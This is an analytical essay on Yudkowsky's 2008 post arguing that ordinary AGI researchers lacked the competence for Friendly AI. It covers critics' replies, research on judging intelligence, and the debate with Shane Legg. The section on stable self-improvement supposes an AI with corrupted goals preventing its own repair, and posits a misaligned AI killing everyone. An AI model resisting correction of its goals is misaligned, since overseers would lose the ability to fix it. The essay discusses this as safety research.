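# Yudkowsky's "Above-Average AI Scientists": why he thought ordinary competence would not be enough for Friendly AI

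## What is the post, and what was its author trying to do in 2008?

*Above-Average AI Scientists* is a post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 28 September 2008. It is about the small group of people then trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to handle the full range of problems that people can. Yudkowsky argues that most of them were able but ordinary scientists, drawn to AGI because they did not see how hard it was, and that the danger came from what they might piece together as a community. Two days later, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he added that a project could follow the rules of science, be the best one available, and still kill everyone.

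Yudkowsky turned 29 in September 2008. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit he had co-founded in 2000, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He held no academic post and described himself as "an independent scholar, not much beholden". He shared the blog Overcoming Bias with the economist Robin Hanson and was posting there almost daily in late September. The blog was mainly about the ways people reason badly. According to MIRI's *Rationality* (2015), he wrote several hundred essays between 2006 and 2009 for Overcoming Bias and for LessWrong, which he founded in 2009. The older posts later moved to LessWrong with their original comments.

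Most AI researchers at the time worked on narrow systems that did one kind of task. Yudkowsky calls AGI a "tiny little subfield" that had only just begun to hold its own conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2007 volume edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, included a chapter by Yudkowsky. He was describing people he met at lunch, some of whom read his posts. Goertzel argued with him in the comments under the 30 September post, as did Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

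### Friendly AI and Bayesian reasoning

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used his own term, Friendly AI, for a benevolent AI and tried to describe the design it would need. By 2008 his requirements were stricter. The AI would have to keep goals that were good for humanity while it rewrote itself to become more intelligent, and its builders would need a theory precise enough for them to know beforehand that those goals would survive. He also denied that anyone could build the intelligence first and add the friendliness afterwards, telling Legg in the comments to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI" (Yudkowsky, 2008).

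Some of his readers found the term "Friendly AI" unclear. One complained in the same thread that hundreds of posts on the blog discussed it and none seemed to explain what it meant. Another wanted a formal definition before taking Yudkowsky's pronouncements seriously. That was a fair request, but Yudkowsky could not meet it in 2008 because arriving at a definition was much of the work he had set himself.

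"AGI" can also mean something weaker than the machines Yudkowsky was worried about in 2008. When LessWrong members reread the old posts together in 2012, one of them asked on the *SEQ RERUN* page for this post whether AGI was any different from what ordinary AI researchers were after. This reader thought a robot as useful as a bad minimum-wage worker would already be a breakthrough. Another member answered that on LessWrong the word usually meant something far more powerful, and that "superhuman optimizers" would cause less confusion.

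Bayesian reasoning, the standard by which he judged other thinkers, treats a belief as a probability and revises it by a fixed rule when evidence comes in. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

As an invented example, suppose one AGI project in a hundred rests on a sound theory, and that half of sound projects publish their mathematics, compared with one in twenty unsound ones. A sound project is then ten times as likely to publish as an unsound one. When a project publishes, the odds that it is sound rise from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, or about 9 per cent. The publication is strong evidence, but the project is still probably unsound. Bayes' rule also leaves no room for complete certainty. As LessWrong's *2008 Articles Summaries* put it, a belief held with probability 1 could never change,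 whatever the evidence. Someone who "speaks fluent Bayesian", in Yudkowsky's phrase, thinks this way without effort, and he exempts such people from everything he says about AGI researchers.

### The plan he had given up

The post belongs to an autobiographical series, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, in which Yudkowsky treats his past as a case study in irrational belief. He labels his former selves by year, as in "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2001", and writes about them almost as separate characters.

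Eliezer1997 wanted an intelligence explosion to happen as soon as possible. He expected an AI that could improve itself to set one off, with each version designing a more intelligent one, and he assumed that the result would be too intelligent to go wrong. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to November 1996, when he was 17. "Coding a Transhuman AI" followed in 1998 and "The Plan to Singularity" in 1999. By 2001 he had accepted Friendly AI as a precaution, but he did not really believe that the AI could go wrong.

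Trying to write a science fiction story changed Yudkowsky's mind. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls that in 2002 he was writing about how natural selection had produced human intelligence, and he thought of the two as opposites, one blind and the other able to look ahead. Emil Gilliam, who had read a draft, asked whether his picture of an AI stayed too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that human engineers would probably find a completely alien mind too difficult to build. Then he tried to write the story, which was about a physical effect that worked across time and forced a chosen outcome to occur, with no mind or evolution involved. This gave him a third case, and he saw that all three squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

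On this view, an AI has a model that links its possible actions to their outcomes, and a utility function that scores those outcomes. The AI steers toward whatever scores highest. It can do this with a sensible utility function or a pointless one, so intelligence alone does not protect against a pointless one. Yudkowsky re-examined his 1997 design with this in mind and concluded that it would have wiped out the human species. Roughly, it would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools without any goal to use them for, such as "computers without programs to run".

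All of this comes from Yudkowsky's memory six years later, which he admits is shaky. He could not bear to reread his old writing, people who had been present had already corrected him once, and he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. He dates the realisation to late 2002, while LessWrong wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the final "catastrophic enlightenment" to 2003. There was also no working program, so his verdict is about what the design would have done, to the extent that it was coherent enough to do anything. He declined to tell himself either that he had nearly destroyed the world or that he had never come close.

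By 2008 Yudkowsky had spent about six years holding off on writing the code he had once wanted to rush out. He was trying to work out the theory first, which he thought earned a person no standing in AGI. He challenged readers to name anyone else who intended to build an AGI, admitted to lacking a particular piece of knowledge, and was looking for it. Goertzel replied that this was just theoretical AI research, which a fair share of academics did, though he granted that Yudkowsky's motives were a little unusual. Goertzel seems right about the activity, but few of the academics he had in mind would have said they meant to eventually build an AGI.

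People kept telling Yudkowsky that his work on Friendly AI made no difference, because a better-funded researcher would get to AI first. Journalists kept asking him whether the world needed laws to stop such researchers. *Above-Average AI Scientists* is partly his answer to both, which he gives by describing who the researchers were.

### Where the post can be found

Anyone who reads *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* in its standard order today will miss *Above-Average AI Scientists*. The post's footer still places it in that series, between *Competent Elites* and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. The LessWrong wiki's *Original Sequences*, which preserves the older arrangement, lists fourteen posts in the series, with *Competent Elites* tenth and *Above-Average AI Scientists* eleventh.

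The 2015 book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* collected around 340 of the essays. Its version of the series has twelve posts and leaves out two, *Competent Elites* and *Above-Average AI Scientists*. The current LessWrong list, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky 2017), has the same twelve in the same order, plus an introduction by Rob Bensinger. An older wiki list of eleven posts also lacks both. The LessWrong wiki mentions that the book omits some of the original posts but gives no reason for omitting these two.

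*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* opens with a reference to a would-be AGI builder who had a funded project and turned out to be a creationist. The book keeps that sentence but omits "Above-Average AI Scientists", which tells the story behind it.

### The two posts before it

*Above-Average AI Scientists* is the third of three posts about differences in ability. In the first, Yudkowsky placed himself near the top but below someone else. He knew the posts could annoy readers. He opened the second, *Competent Elites*, by advising anyone who had disliked the previous day's post to avoid it, and opened the third by telling those who had disliked the last two that they should "definitely skip this one".

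That someone is E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*. In *The Level Above Mine*, Yudkowsky says he lent the book to a friend, Mike Li, who told him Jaynes was like a thousand-year-old vampire. Yudkowsky understood at once, since vampires in fantasy fiction grow more powerful with age. He asked whether he gave Li the same impression, and Li, embarrassed, said no. Yudkowsky also asked another acquaintance, Marcello Herreshoff, if he knew anyone with substantially more native intelligence than Yudkowsky, and Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway. Yudkowsky considers whether Conway had simply mastered his subject more fully, or had a mind specialised in another direction, then allows that he himself might just be "strictly dumber than Conway".

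He calls these differences "levels", an informal term for grades of intellectual ability that one person senses in another from talk or writing, without a test. The post gives one rule about them, that people cannot tell apart levels too far above their own. As evidence, he recalls an earnest stranger who once told him that he was very bright and "ought to go to college". He suggests that the levels may start to blur about one standard deviation above one's own, a figure he calls a "cool-sounding wild guess". He later uses the word in a different sense without saying so. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* he puts an average engineer at least six levels above natural selection, and when a reader queried this he explained that he meant a different sort of level. The six came from the number of zeros in a million, because he had guessed that an engineer can do in one year what takes evolution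 a million.

*The Level Above Mine* also contains his plainest statement of why he was writing. He hoped that "some younger mind" would read him and surpass him. He feared that he had spent too much of his youth on things other than mathematics and might stop making progress at 40. In that case, the useful thing to leave behind was a record of what had worked, with warnings about the mistakes. He refused to console himself with the idea that a person less brilliant than Jaynes can still do important work, writing, "That's not how it works."

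Yudkowsky's *Competent Elites*, posted the next day, describes his surprise as a young man at finding that many executives and investors, whom he knew mostly from books, were very able. He had expected venture capitalists to be fools in suits. Then he heard one of them, Steve Jurvetson, rebut an analogy between nanotechnology and the immune system by pointing out that natural viruses trade deadliness against spread. This was a better rebuttal than the one Yudkowsky had been waiting in line to give. At a private gathering where about half the guests ran something, usually a technology company, people followed hard topics faster than he was used to and took up others' suggestions more readily. They also seemed "happier and more alive". He guessed that what makes a real executive is the ability to function with nobody above them to catch their errors.

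He found the same thing in science. Yudkowsky thought that Rodney Brooks, a former director of the AI laboratory at MIT, had a dreadful theory of robotics, but Brooks still struck him as formidable. He wrote that he wondered why, since he couldn't recall any striking idea from the talk and hadn't spoken with Brooks for long. He ranked partners at lesser-known venture capital firms somewhere below Brooks and Jurvetson. They could hold up their end of a conversation but didn't sound very original. The few members of Congress he had met seemed to him to be at about the same level.

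He calls his experience "an extremely biased sample" of the powerful, because he met them only at events run by the sort of person who would invite him, and there he sought out the interesting ones. That selection alone could produce much of the difference he saw. He had even less evidence about ordinary AI scientists. His picture of them came largely from one mainstream conference, where he looked at posters, read some of the papers and talked to people over lunch, and he left early.

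## How does the post rank AGI researchers, and is the ranking reliable?

*Above-Average AI Scientists* opens with a man who was eager to work on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky couldn't convince him that he had no hope of succeeding. The man said that if a Master's degree in chemistry didn't make someone intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would have trouble finding any help at all. Yudkowsky answers that there are levels of ability above even the best person alive that nobody has reached. He doubts that the world's best physicist in the time of ancient Greece could have imagined Newton. The best person available for a job may therefore still not be good enough for it. In the rest of the post, Yudkowsky applies this idea to the people who were trying to build AGI.

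### The creationist at lunch

At one of the first AGI conferences, Yudkowsky met a man who didn't believe in evolution and was head of a funded project at a major corporation, with AGI as its declared goal. When Yudkowsky made a remark about evolutionary psychology at lunch, the man explained that he rejected evolution because the Bible said otherwise. He had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, many more years of experience and a great deal of computing power, and Yudkowsky guessed that he earned at least three times as much. Like nearly everyone in the field, he was already writing code without waiting for a theory. He was just the sort of person people had in mind when they told Yudkowsky that somebody else would get to AI first.

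Yudkowsky says this was when he understood "on a gut level" that nobody had to pass a test to start an AGI project. One case is enough to support that conclusion, at least for any test a creationist would fail. But it provides almost no information about the average AGI researcher, so Yudkowsky needs other evidence for claims about the average.

He also thought the lunch had exposed a mistake in his own thinking, which he calls living in the "should-universe", the world as it would be if people were as fit for their tasks as the stakes demand. People can make this mistake through wild optimism, but Yudkowsky had made it in a less obvious way. Although he knew that AGI researchers fell short of what he thought they should be, he still described each of them as the ideal researcher plus a "diff", a programmer's word for a list of the differences between two files. He could therefore list what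 they lacked but not explain how they had come to be in the field.

Yudkowsky prefers to explain AGI researchers by starting from their motives and beliefs and working forward. His example is Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who at 12 tried to write a program that would learn from experience, pass for human in conversation and obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Aaronson finished the user interface and got stuck on the part that had to understand the question. He tried because he thought an AI would be cool and didn't quite see why it was hard, and it would be silly to explain the attempt by listing the ways a child differed from an ideal AGI researcher. Applied to adult researchers, the same method makes the creationist unsurprising. Most scientists regard religion as having nothing to do with their research, so a creationist who dreams of solving a famous problem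 has no reason to think himself unsuited to it.

Aaronson replied in the comments that even at 12 he hadn't really expected to succeed. He had wanted to see how far he could get, and thought the day well spent. He asked whether some of the AGI researchers might be less foolish than they seemed, since people who build systems and play with them may succeed at something, even if it isn't AGI. Yudkowsky answered that a person can also learn something by taking an alarm clock apart, and that anyone who sets out to do something should hold themselves to doing it. That is fair advice, but it doesn't address the difficulty Aaronson's comment raises. If people announce a goal they don't expect to reach, the announcement is poor evidence that they have misjudged how hard it is.

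### Where he put them

Yudkowsky was most struck by how "ordinary" the researchers at AGI conferences were. He puts the average attendee one level above the average attendee at the mainstream AI conference he had walked out of, and about level with a partner at a lesser-known venture capital firm. He puts them below the big names of mainstream AI, such as John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", and Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google, both of whom he had met.

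Yudkowsky allows exceptions. One was a quick young man who spoke "fluent Bayesian", although he turned out to work at a hedge fund. Another was the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who did not strike Yudkowsky as ranking below Norvig or McCarthy. He suggests that readers who hadn't been to the conferences compare personal websites. He says that the way Norvig or McCarthy talks on his site gives a sense of a formidable mind, even leaving aside his accomplishments, and that a typical AGI project leader's site does not.

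This comparison is lopsided because it sets the average member of one group against the most famous members of another. Almost any group would lose, and by Yudkowsky's own account the average mainstream researcher would lose by more. To show that something was wrong with AGI in particular, he has to argue that the field had fewer outstanding people than expected for its size.

### Why the ablest people might stay away

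He argues for this by pointing to a selection effect, a pattern in a group that comes from who joins it. In the early days, he says, someone as bright as McCarthy would take on AGI because nobody knew it was difficult. McCarthy eventually realised, with regret, that he couldn't do it. By 2008 a person of Norvig's ability could see this beforehand and would build a successful career in mainstream AI. That left AGI to people who didn't understand the difficulty, including postdocs who had dreamed up a design and couldn't give it up.

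An invented example shows how this differs from top researchers simply being rare. Suppose there are 100,000 AI researchers, of whom 1,000 are outstanding. If one in every hundred goes into AGI regardless of ability, the field has 1,000 members, of whom 10, or 1 per cent, are outstanding. Now suppose that the outstanding researchers mostly see the difficulty, so only one in a thousand of them goes in, while other researchers still join at one in a hundred. The field then has 991 members, of whom one, or about 0.1 per cent, is outstanding.

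A visitor to a conference of 100 people would find nearly all of them ordinary with or without the selection effect. The visitor would meet no outstanding people about 37 per cent of the time if such people are merely rare, and about 90 per cent of the time if the selection effect is also real. Meeting none is therefore only about two and a half times as likely with the selection effect, which makes it fairly weak evidence. Meeting even one person like Omohundro would be evidence against the selection effect, since that happens 63 per cent of the time under rarity alone and 10 per cent with the effect. Yudkowsky doesn't say how many people he met, so nobody can run the calculation on his actual experience.

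The selection effect also doesn't explain half of his ranking. If people went into AGI only because they didn't see how hard it was, and less able people were more likely to make that mistake, AGI researchers should have been a little worse on average than mainstream ones, but he found them a level better. Something else, which the post doesn't discuss, must have drawn in more able people or put off weaker ones. It may have been ambition, or curiosity about an unfashionable subject.

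Yudkowsky also assumes that the ablest people know what they can and cannot do. People in general are not very good at this. According to *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence*, people's ratings of their own intelligence usually correlate at about .30 with their test scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Norvig, judging a technical problem in his own field, was surely better placed than someone guessing their own IQ. But he and others like him also had simpler reasons to stay out of AGI in 2008, since mainstream AI offered the jobs and the recognition. Those reasons would have kept top people out of AGI whether or not they had thought about its difficulty.

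Both explanations make the ranking temporary. Yudkowsky says that a breakthrough might refill the field with "Norvig-class minds", in which case nobody could use what researchers understood in 2008 to predict what later ones would understand.

### Whether a creationist could build a mind

Yudkowsky holds that no creationist today could know enough about thinking to build an AGI, or think well enough to find the necessary theory. He extends this to a larger group, the AGI enthusiasts who spoke reverently of the "spiritual". In his view, they had never learned to explain mental events in terms of nonmental parts, which anyone building a mind would have to do. One commenter argued more simply that a creationist is wrong about how natural intelligence arose and so will go wrong in making artificial intelligence.

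Yudkowsky expected someone to bring up Newton, who was a Christian, and replied in advance that Newton had an easier problem, since he "only had to invent first-year undergraduate stuff". He was joking, but his point was that anyone who judges Newton's religion by modern standards should judge his physics by them too. Newton's beliefs about creation look unreasonable only to people who have read Darwin, just as calculus looks easy only to people who were taught it. Newton had no theory of evolution to reject, so he is a poor counterexample.

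A commenter offered a better list of people with "apparently irrational religious views" who had made major contributions to the theory of rationality or to technical philosophy. It included the game theorist Robert Aumann, the logician Saul Kripke, and Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century clergyman after whom Bayesian reasoning is named. The reply about Newton also applies to Bayes, but Aumann and Kripke were modern, and they show that religious people can do first-rate work on reasoning. The commenter didn't call any of them creationists, though, and people can be religious without rejecting biology. Kary Mullis, whom the commenter also mentioned, is a closer example. He won a Nobel Prize for a method of copying DNA and denied that HIV causes AIDS, so he rejected well-established science close to his own speciality. But his achievement was a laboratory technique, whereas Yudkowsky was talking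 about a theory of minds.

Yudkowsky then challenged his critics to say whether someone could have the knowledge and intelligence to build a mind from scratch, reliably and alone, and yet be a creationist. Ben Goertzel strongly agreed that someone could. He wrote that understanding the mind was separate from beliefs about the origin of the universe. He added that "creationism" covers many different beliefs, none of which he held, as he was a lifelong atheist. He thought that any statistical link between creationism and lower IQ was too weak to tell you much about a particular person once you knew other things about them.

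Yudkowsky seems to have followed the same rule when it suited him. A commenter said that a reference to "weird psi experiments" in a recording had shaken their faith in Omohundro. Yudkowsky evidently replied that Omohundro had once corrected him about Gödel's theorem, a famous result in logic, and that he didn't forget that sort of thing. This evidence of skill outweighed the suspicious remark, but he describes no comparable evidence about the creationist.

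Creationism is some evidence against a researcher's ability to build an AGI, though Goertzel is right that it isn't conclusive. How much it matters depends on whether building an AGI requires a correct theory of how minds work. Yudkowsky was sure that building one reliably did, and his challenge included the word "reliably". Creationism would matter much less for someone who might succeed by trial and error. When another commenter accused him of claiming "sorting-hat vision", after the hat in the Harry Potter books that reads pupils' characters, he made the same distinction, replying that he hadn't said these people couldn't contribute to AGI, only that "they couldn't have cracked it".

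### Hanson's and Goertzel's objections

The creationist was one man. Yudkowsky ranked everybody else on impressions, and two of his critics attacked these from different sides.

Robin Hanson pointed out that famous people might seem intelligent to Yudkowsky because he judged intelligence by the same signs as everyone else. Those signs could have won them their jobs and reputations. In that case, his agreement with the world's opinion would not confirm his judgement or their ability. Commenters on Yudkowsky's previous post had made similar complaints. One said that people at the top are good at seeming smart to each other, and told him to look at what they had produced. Another noted that chief executives are chosen partly for their ability to appear smart.

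Goertzel doubted that people could be ranked on a single scale. He accepted that they could be ranked on specific skills, such as proving theorems or designing biology experiments. But nobody knew which abilities would matter most for AGI, and he suspected that Yudkowsky gave the highest ratings to people who excelled at the kind of thinking Yudkowsky valued. Someone Yudkowsky dismissed as mediocre might be outstanding in a way that he would have trouble recognizing. Goertzel said "maybe" several times and claimed no special insight of his own. When he had to hire someone, he just made his best guess. After another commenter, Michael Vassar, wrote that he would be astounded to meet a creationist at his own level, Goertzel asked whether "level" meant IQ, accomplishments or "degree of agreement with your belief system".

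Yudkowsky took Hanson's point seriously and gave three replies. First, he had talked about mathematics with people like Omohundro, and nobody can fake mathematics. He had also met people who were socially awkward but mathematically intelligent, and he hadn't rated them lower for their awkwardness. Second, he was drawing only gross distinctions, which is easier than choosing among 20 almost equally qualified job candidates. Third, he had no better measure to use. An interviewer who doubts their own impressions can fall back on a candidate's grades, but there were no grades for building AGI.

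The reply about mathematics supports Yudkowsky's judgements of the people he praised much better than his judgements of the people he didn't. If someone corrects you on Gödel's theorem over lunch, you learn that they know some logic, but you can't conclude that someone doesn't know any just because they talked about other things. Most of the ranking consists of judgements that infer a lack of knowledge in this way.

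Yudkowsky admired Rodney Brooks despite disliking his theories, so he could evidently see ability in someone who thought very differently from him. This counts against Goertzel's objection. But Brooks was already one of the best-known names in AI, and Yudkowsky couldn't say what had impressed him, as Hanson would have predicted.

### What research says about such impressions

Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement for decades, mostly in job interviews. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grades for a term. The interviewers also saw the student's earlier grades and were told that these were the best predictor. Most of them made a second prediction about a student they hadn't met. The interviews made the predictions less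 accurate. Predictions made after an interview correlated at .31 with the actual grades, compared with .61 for predictions made without one. Assuming that the student would repeat their earlier grades would have given .65.

In one version of the experiment, the interviewee secretly gave meaningless answers for the second half of the interview. The answer was yes if the last two words of the question began with letters from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. The interviewers didn't notice, and they were as likely as the others to say they had learned a lot about the person. In a follow-up, 64 students watched recorded interviews and did no better or worse with them than without them, so the harm may depend on the setting. The first result was based on only seven sets of grades, which is another reason not to rely too much on the exact figures.

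The evidence from real workplaces is broader. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, re-examined earlier reviews of hiring methods and found that their statistical corrections had made most methods look better than they were. The same team set out the new figures in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). Impressions from unstructured interviews have an average correlation of .19 with later job performance, half the earlier estimate of .38. A conversation at a conference lunch is close to the extreme of this kind of interview. Structured interviews, with questions planned beforehand, reach .42. The results for unstructured interviews vary widely between settings, and in about one setting in ten the correlation is zero or negative.

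Other research gives more support to first impressions. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* describes a review by Ambady and Rosenthal, who found that brief observation of strangers predicted outcomes such as a teacher's effectiveness with a correlation of .39. Watching for longer didn't improve the predictions. However, one of the outcomes was a supervisor's evaluation, which may be partly another impression, so Hanson's objection applies to it as well.

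Work on intelligence itself gives his objection more support. In *Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women*, people rated the intelligence of 80 strangers from their faces. Men's and women's ratings agreed very closely, with a correlation of .88, and correlated with attractiveness at .76, but they correlated with IQ only for the men's faces. So people can agree about who is clever and still be wrong. Individual judges also differ widely. In *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces*, 89 people rated 30 faces, and their average accuracy for intelligence was .13. The least accurate judge scored −.44, which means they tended to rate the less intelligent people higher. Faces alone carry less information than conversation, but even acquaintances' ratings of someone's intelligence are only moderately accurate, with a correlation of about .29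 with that person's test score, according to the study of twins.

Yudkowsky claimed that a judge needs to be of "sufficient level" to see the difference between AGI researchers and the big names. Taken alone, this claim is convenient for him, since it lets him discount anyone who doesn't see the difference. A later commenter wondered whether people could be tested blind on how well they told levels apart. Christoph Heine and colleagues have since run something close to that test, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*. They measured the intelligence of 50 people, then showed 198 strangers one-minute videos of them doing things like reading out a weather report or explaining the word "symmetry". More intelligent viewers judged the speakers' intelligence more accurately, and good judges relied on how clearly the speakers spoke and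 on what they said. But the advantage was small. RiotIQ's *The good judge of intelligence*, a forum post about the study, gives a correlation of about .21 between viewers' intelligence and their accuracy. So Yudkowsky was right that ability helps, and the content of a technical conversation is a better clue than a face, but nothing in the result suggests that ability makes anyone's judgement reliable.

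Some arithmetic can test his reply about gross distinctions. If impressions have a correlation of .3 with real ability, and both follow a bell curve, someone abler than about 98 per cent of people would make a better impression than someone of average ability only about two times in three. That is a gross difference in ability by most standards. For the judge to be right 19 times in 20, the correlation would have to be about .76, and none of these studies found a correlation close to that for brief contact.

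Yudkowsky was comparing groups, so random mistakes about individuals would tend to cancel out when he averaged over a whole conference. If he had a consistent bias, such as overrating people who talked fast or reasoned in probabilities, averaging would not remove it, because he would have made the same error with every group.

Yudkowsky asked what he should assume about AGI researchers if his impressions of them counted for little, and he pointed out that treating them as average scientists would rank them lower than he had. He was right about that. Most people in any field are ordinary, and we can know this without meeting them. His claim that the most capable people had stayed away from AGI needs more support, and he offered little beyond his impressions.

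## Why would ordinary competence fall short for Friendly AI?

Ordinary scientists do most of the work in every field, and science gets along well enough. So even if Yudkowsky was right about who the AGI researchers were, he still had to say why ordinary ability would fail at this particular job. He never set the argument out in steps, but three of its premises come from *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*:

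1. How hard it is to build a Friendly AI depends only on the problem. Being better than every rival doesn't make it any easier.
2. A powerful AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so nobody would be left to correct the mistake.
3. A researcher can follow every rule of science and still make that mistake.

A fourth comes from *Above-Average AI Scientists*:

4. Most people trying to build AGI hold themselves to normal standards and don't suspect that this job demands more.

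Yudkowsky concludes that such people will fail if they go ahead, however decent and diligent they are, and that they should stop until they know enough to succeed.

Yudkowsky says he saw that ordinary competence would fall short when he understood that he was "not being graded on a curve". He had been watching his rivals, and when he looked past them he saw a "sheer blank wall". He also compares going ahead to stepping on ground that may hide a landmine, where clever arguments for taking the step have no effect on the mine. When he told AGI researchers how few designs would work, some asked how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery. He thought the question sounded like a reply only to people who didn't know the odds.

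A commenter, Tim Tyler, doubted that Friendly AI was a pass-or-fail exam. He expected a range of better and worse outcomes, and warned that treating them as pass-or-fail could cause serious problems. Yudkowsky can accept a range of outcomes and still hold that everybody dies if the work falls below some standard. But if a nearly friendly AI would be much better than an unfriendly one, it makes sense to improve a flawed design and to finish it before a careless rival finishes theirs.

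### Why following the rules of science isn't enough

Yudkowsky had already argued in May 2008 that the scientific method is not strict enough. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, he recalls a theory he held at 18 and now calls stupid. He made sure it had testable consequences and said he wanted to test it, which made him a good scientist by the standards he had learned. Those standards gave him no way to see that he had picked the wrong theory to test.

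Yudkowsky thinks science has good reason to let scientists pursue whatever ideas they like, provided they accept clear results, because later experiments correct the ones who were wrong. At worst, he says, "you waste a couple of decades". A civilization can recover from that delay, but not from an error that kills everyone who might run the next experiment.

Yudkowsky's argument reminded one reader of early accidents in atomic bomb research. In August 1945, the physicist Harry Daghlian dropped a brick onto a plutonium core at Los Alamos and received a fatal dose of radiation. Louis Slotin died after an accident with the same core nine months later, and the laboratory then moved such experiments to remote control. Yudkowsky worried about an accident that, unlike these, would leave no one alive to learn from it.

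Yudkowsky wanted researchers to get more out of the evidence they already had. In his example, 1 per cent of women screened have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80 per cent of those who have it and 10 per cent of those who don't, so a woman with a positive result has a 7.5 per cent chance of having cancer. Nobody is entitled to wait for a more definite experiment before believing that figure, or to round it up out of caution. In the same way, he thought, a researcher could often work out that a theory was unpromising before spending ten years on it.

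But he also warned that a single error in a hundred steps of this kind of reasoning can lead to any conclusion, and in *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* he says that Bayesian methods don't make anybody safe either. Science relies on experiments because people make mistakes in long chains of reasoning, yet he was proposing to rely on such a chain in the one case where a mistake would be fatal. Peter Turney, who had a doctorate in the philosophy of science, commented on that post that building a rational model of the world is like patching a sinking ship, with no chance to start again from a solid foundation. He thought changes had to come in small steps.

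### What Yudkowsky wanted first

Before anyone wrote code, Yudkowsky wanted a theory that would permit "stable self-improvement", with the AI's goals surviving every rewrite. He later explained why rough reliability wouldn't do. Suppose each rewrite has a small chance *p* of corrupting the goals, independent of the others. The chance that the goals survive *n* rewrites is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million risk of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million rewrites and practically no chance of surviving a billion. The risk per rewrite would have to be about one in 100 billion for the goals to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion rewrites. No amount of ordinary testing could establish a risk that low. Yudkowsky hoped that mathematical proof could, because a computer chip follows its instructions almost perfectly.

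The risks add up in this way only if neither the AI nor its builders can spot a corrupted goal and restore it. Yudkowsky would answer that an AI with corrupted goals has no reason to want them restored, and may be able to prevent the repair.

His other two requirements concerned the researcher. The researcher needed a reductionist account of mind, one that explains thinking through parts that don't themselves think, because a programmer can't simply instruct a computer to "understand". The researcher also had to reason fluently with probabilities, because nobody could settle by experiment whether a finished superintelligence was safe.

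### The mob and the six levels

In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky says of researchers who fell short of this that "only the mob of them is dangerous", meaning the AGI community as a whole rather than its individual members. Its members could learn from each other's partial successes and accumulate "hacks", tricks that work although nobody fully understands why. Natural selection produced human intelligence in much this way, by keeping lucky successes and building on them.

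Yudkowsky guessed that an engineer does in a year what takes evolution a million years. His "six levels" are the six factors of ten in that ratio. He didn't take the calculation further, but animals with nervous systems appeared roughly 600 million years ago, so at his rate a hundred engineers could repeat everything evolution has done with brains since then in six years. Mainstream AI researchers had put in far more work than that by 2008 without producing an AGI. Either his rate was much too generous for this task, or hacks don't add up as neatly as he supposed.

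The argument doesn't depend on the exact rate, because faster progress wouldn't by itself bring more control. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people use contraception. Yudkowsky expected the mob to have about as much control over its AI as evolution had over humans, because the mob would also keep whatever worked without knowing its other effects.

Some readers thought he had the danger backwards. One expected an invention with many contributors to be safer for society than a breakthrough in a single lab. That would be true if the contributors could check each other's work and restrain the reckless ones, but a community that freely shares its successes can't easily restrain anyone. Another commenter thought an AI assembled from half-baked theories would find improving itself about as hard as a person would find operating on their own brain. This was a good objection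 to a sudden leap by a lone machine, but it is a weaker one against AI that helps its makers build the next version, which is how companies use it now.

### The exchange with Shane Legg

In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who had just finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, told Yudkowsky that his plan was risky. Legg argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also thought solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving Friendliness first was unlikely to build AGI before others did.

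Yudkowsky replied that Friendly AI was a kind of AGI research that ruled out large parts of the design space as unstable. He told Legg to ignore his rivals and the time pressure of the race, because nobody could see what the problem required while thinking about them. He asked, "Who are you trying to negotiate with?", meaning that a shortage of time would not change those requirements.

This didn't persuade Legg. He argued that Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer methods, and that its work would probably make no difference if another team built AGI first. Most AI researchers he spoke to thought the idea of AGI safety was nuts. He preferred to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", even if that only made it likely, rather than almost certain, to kill everyone.

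Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, answered with an analogy that Yudkowsky liked so much he wondered who was "channeling" him. Someone who knows 100 bits of a 150-bit key gains nothing by finding ten more at the last minute. With 50 bits missing, a guess has about one chance in a million billion of being right. With 40 missing, the chance is about one in a trillion, which is a thousand times better but still hopeless. The analogy applies only if Friendliness works like a lock, which an almost correct key cannot open. Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether Friendliness works that way.

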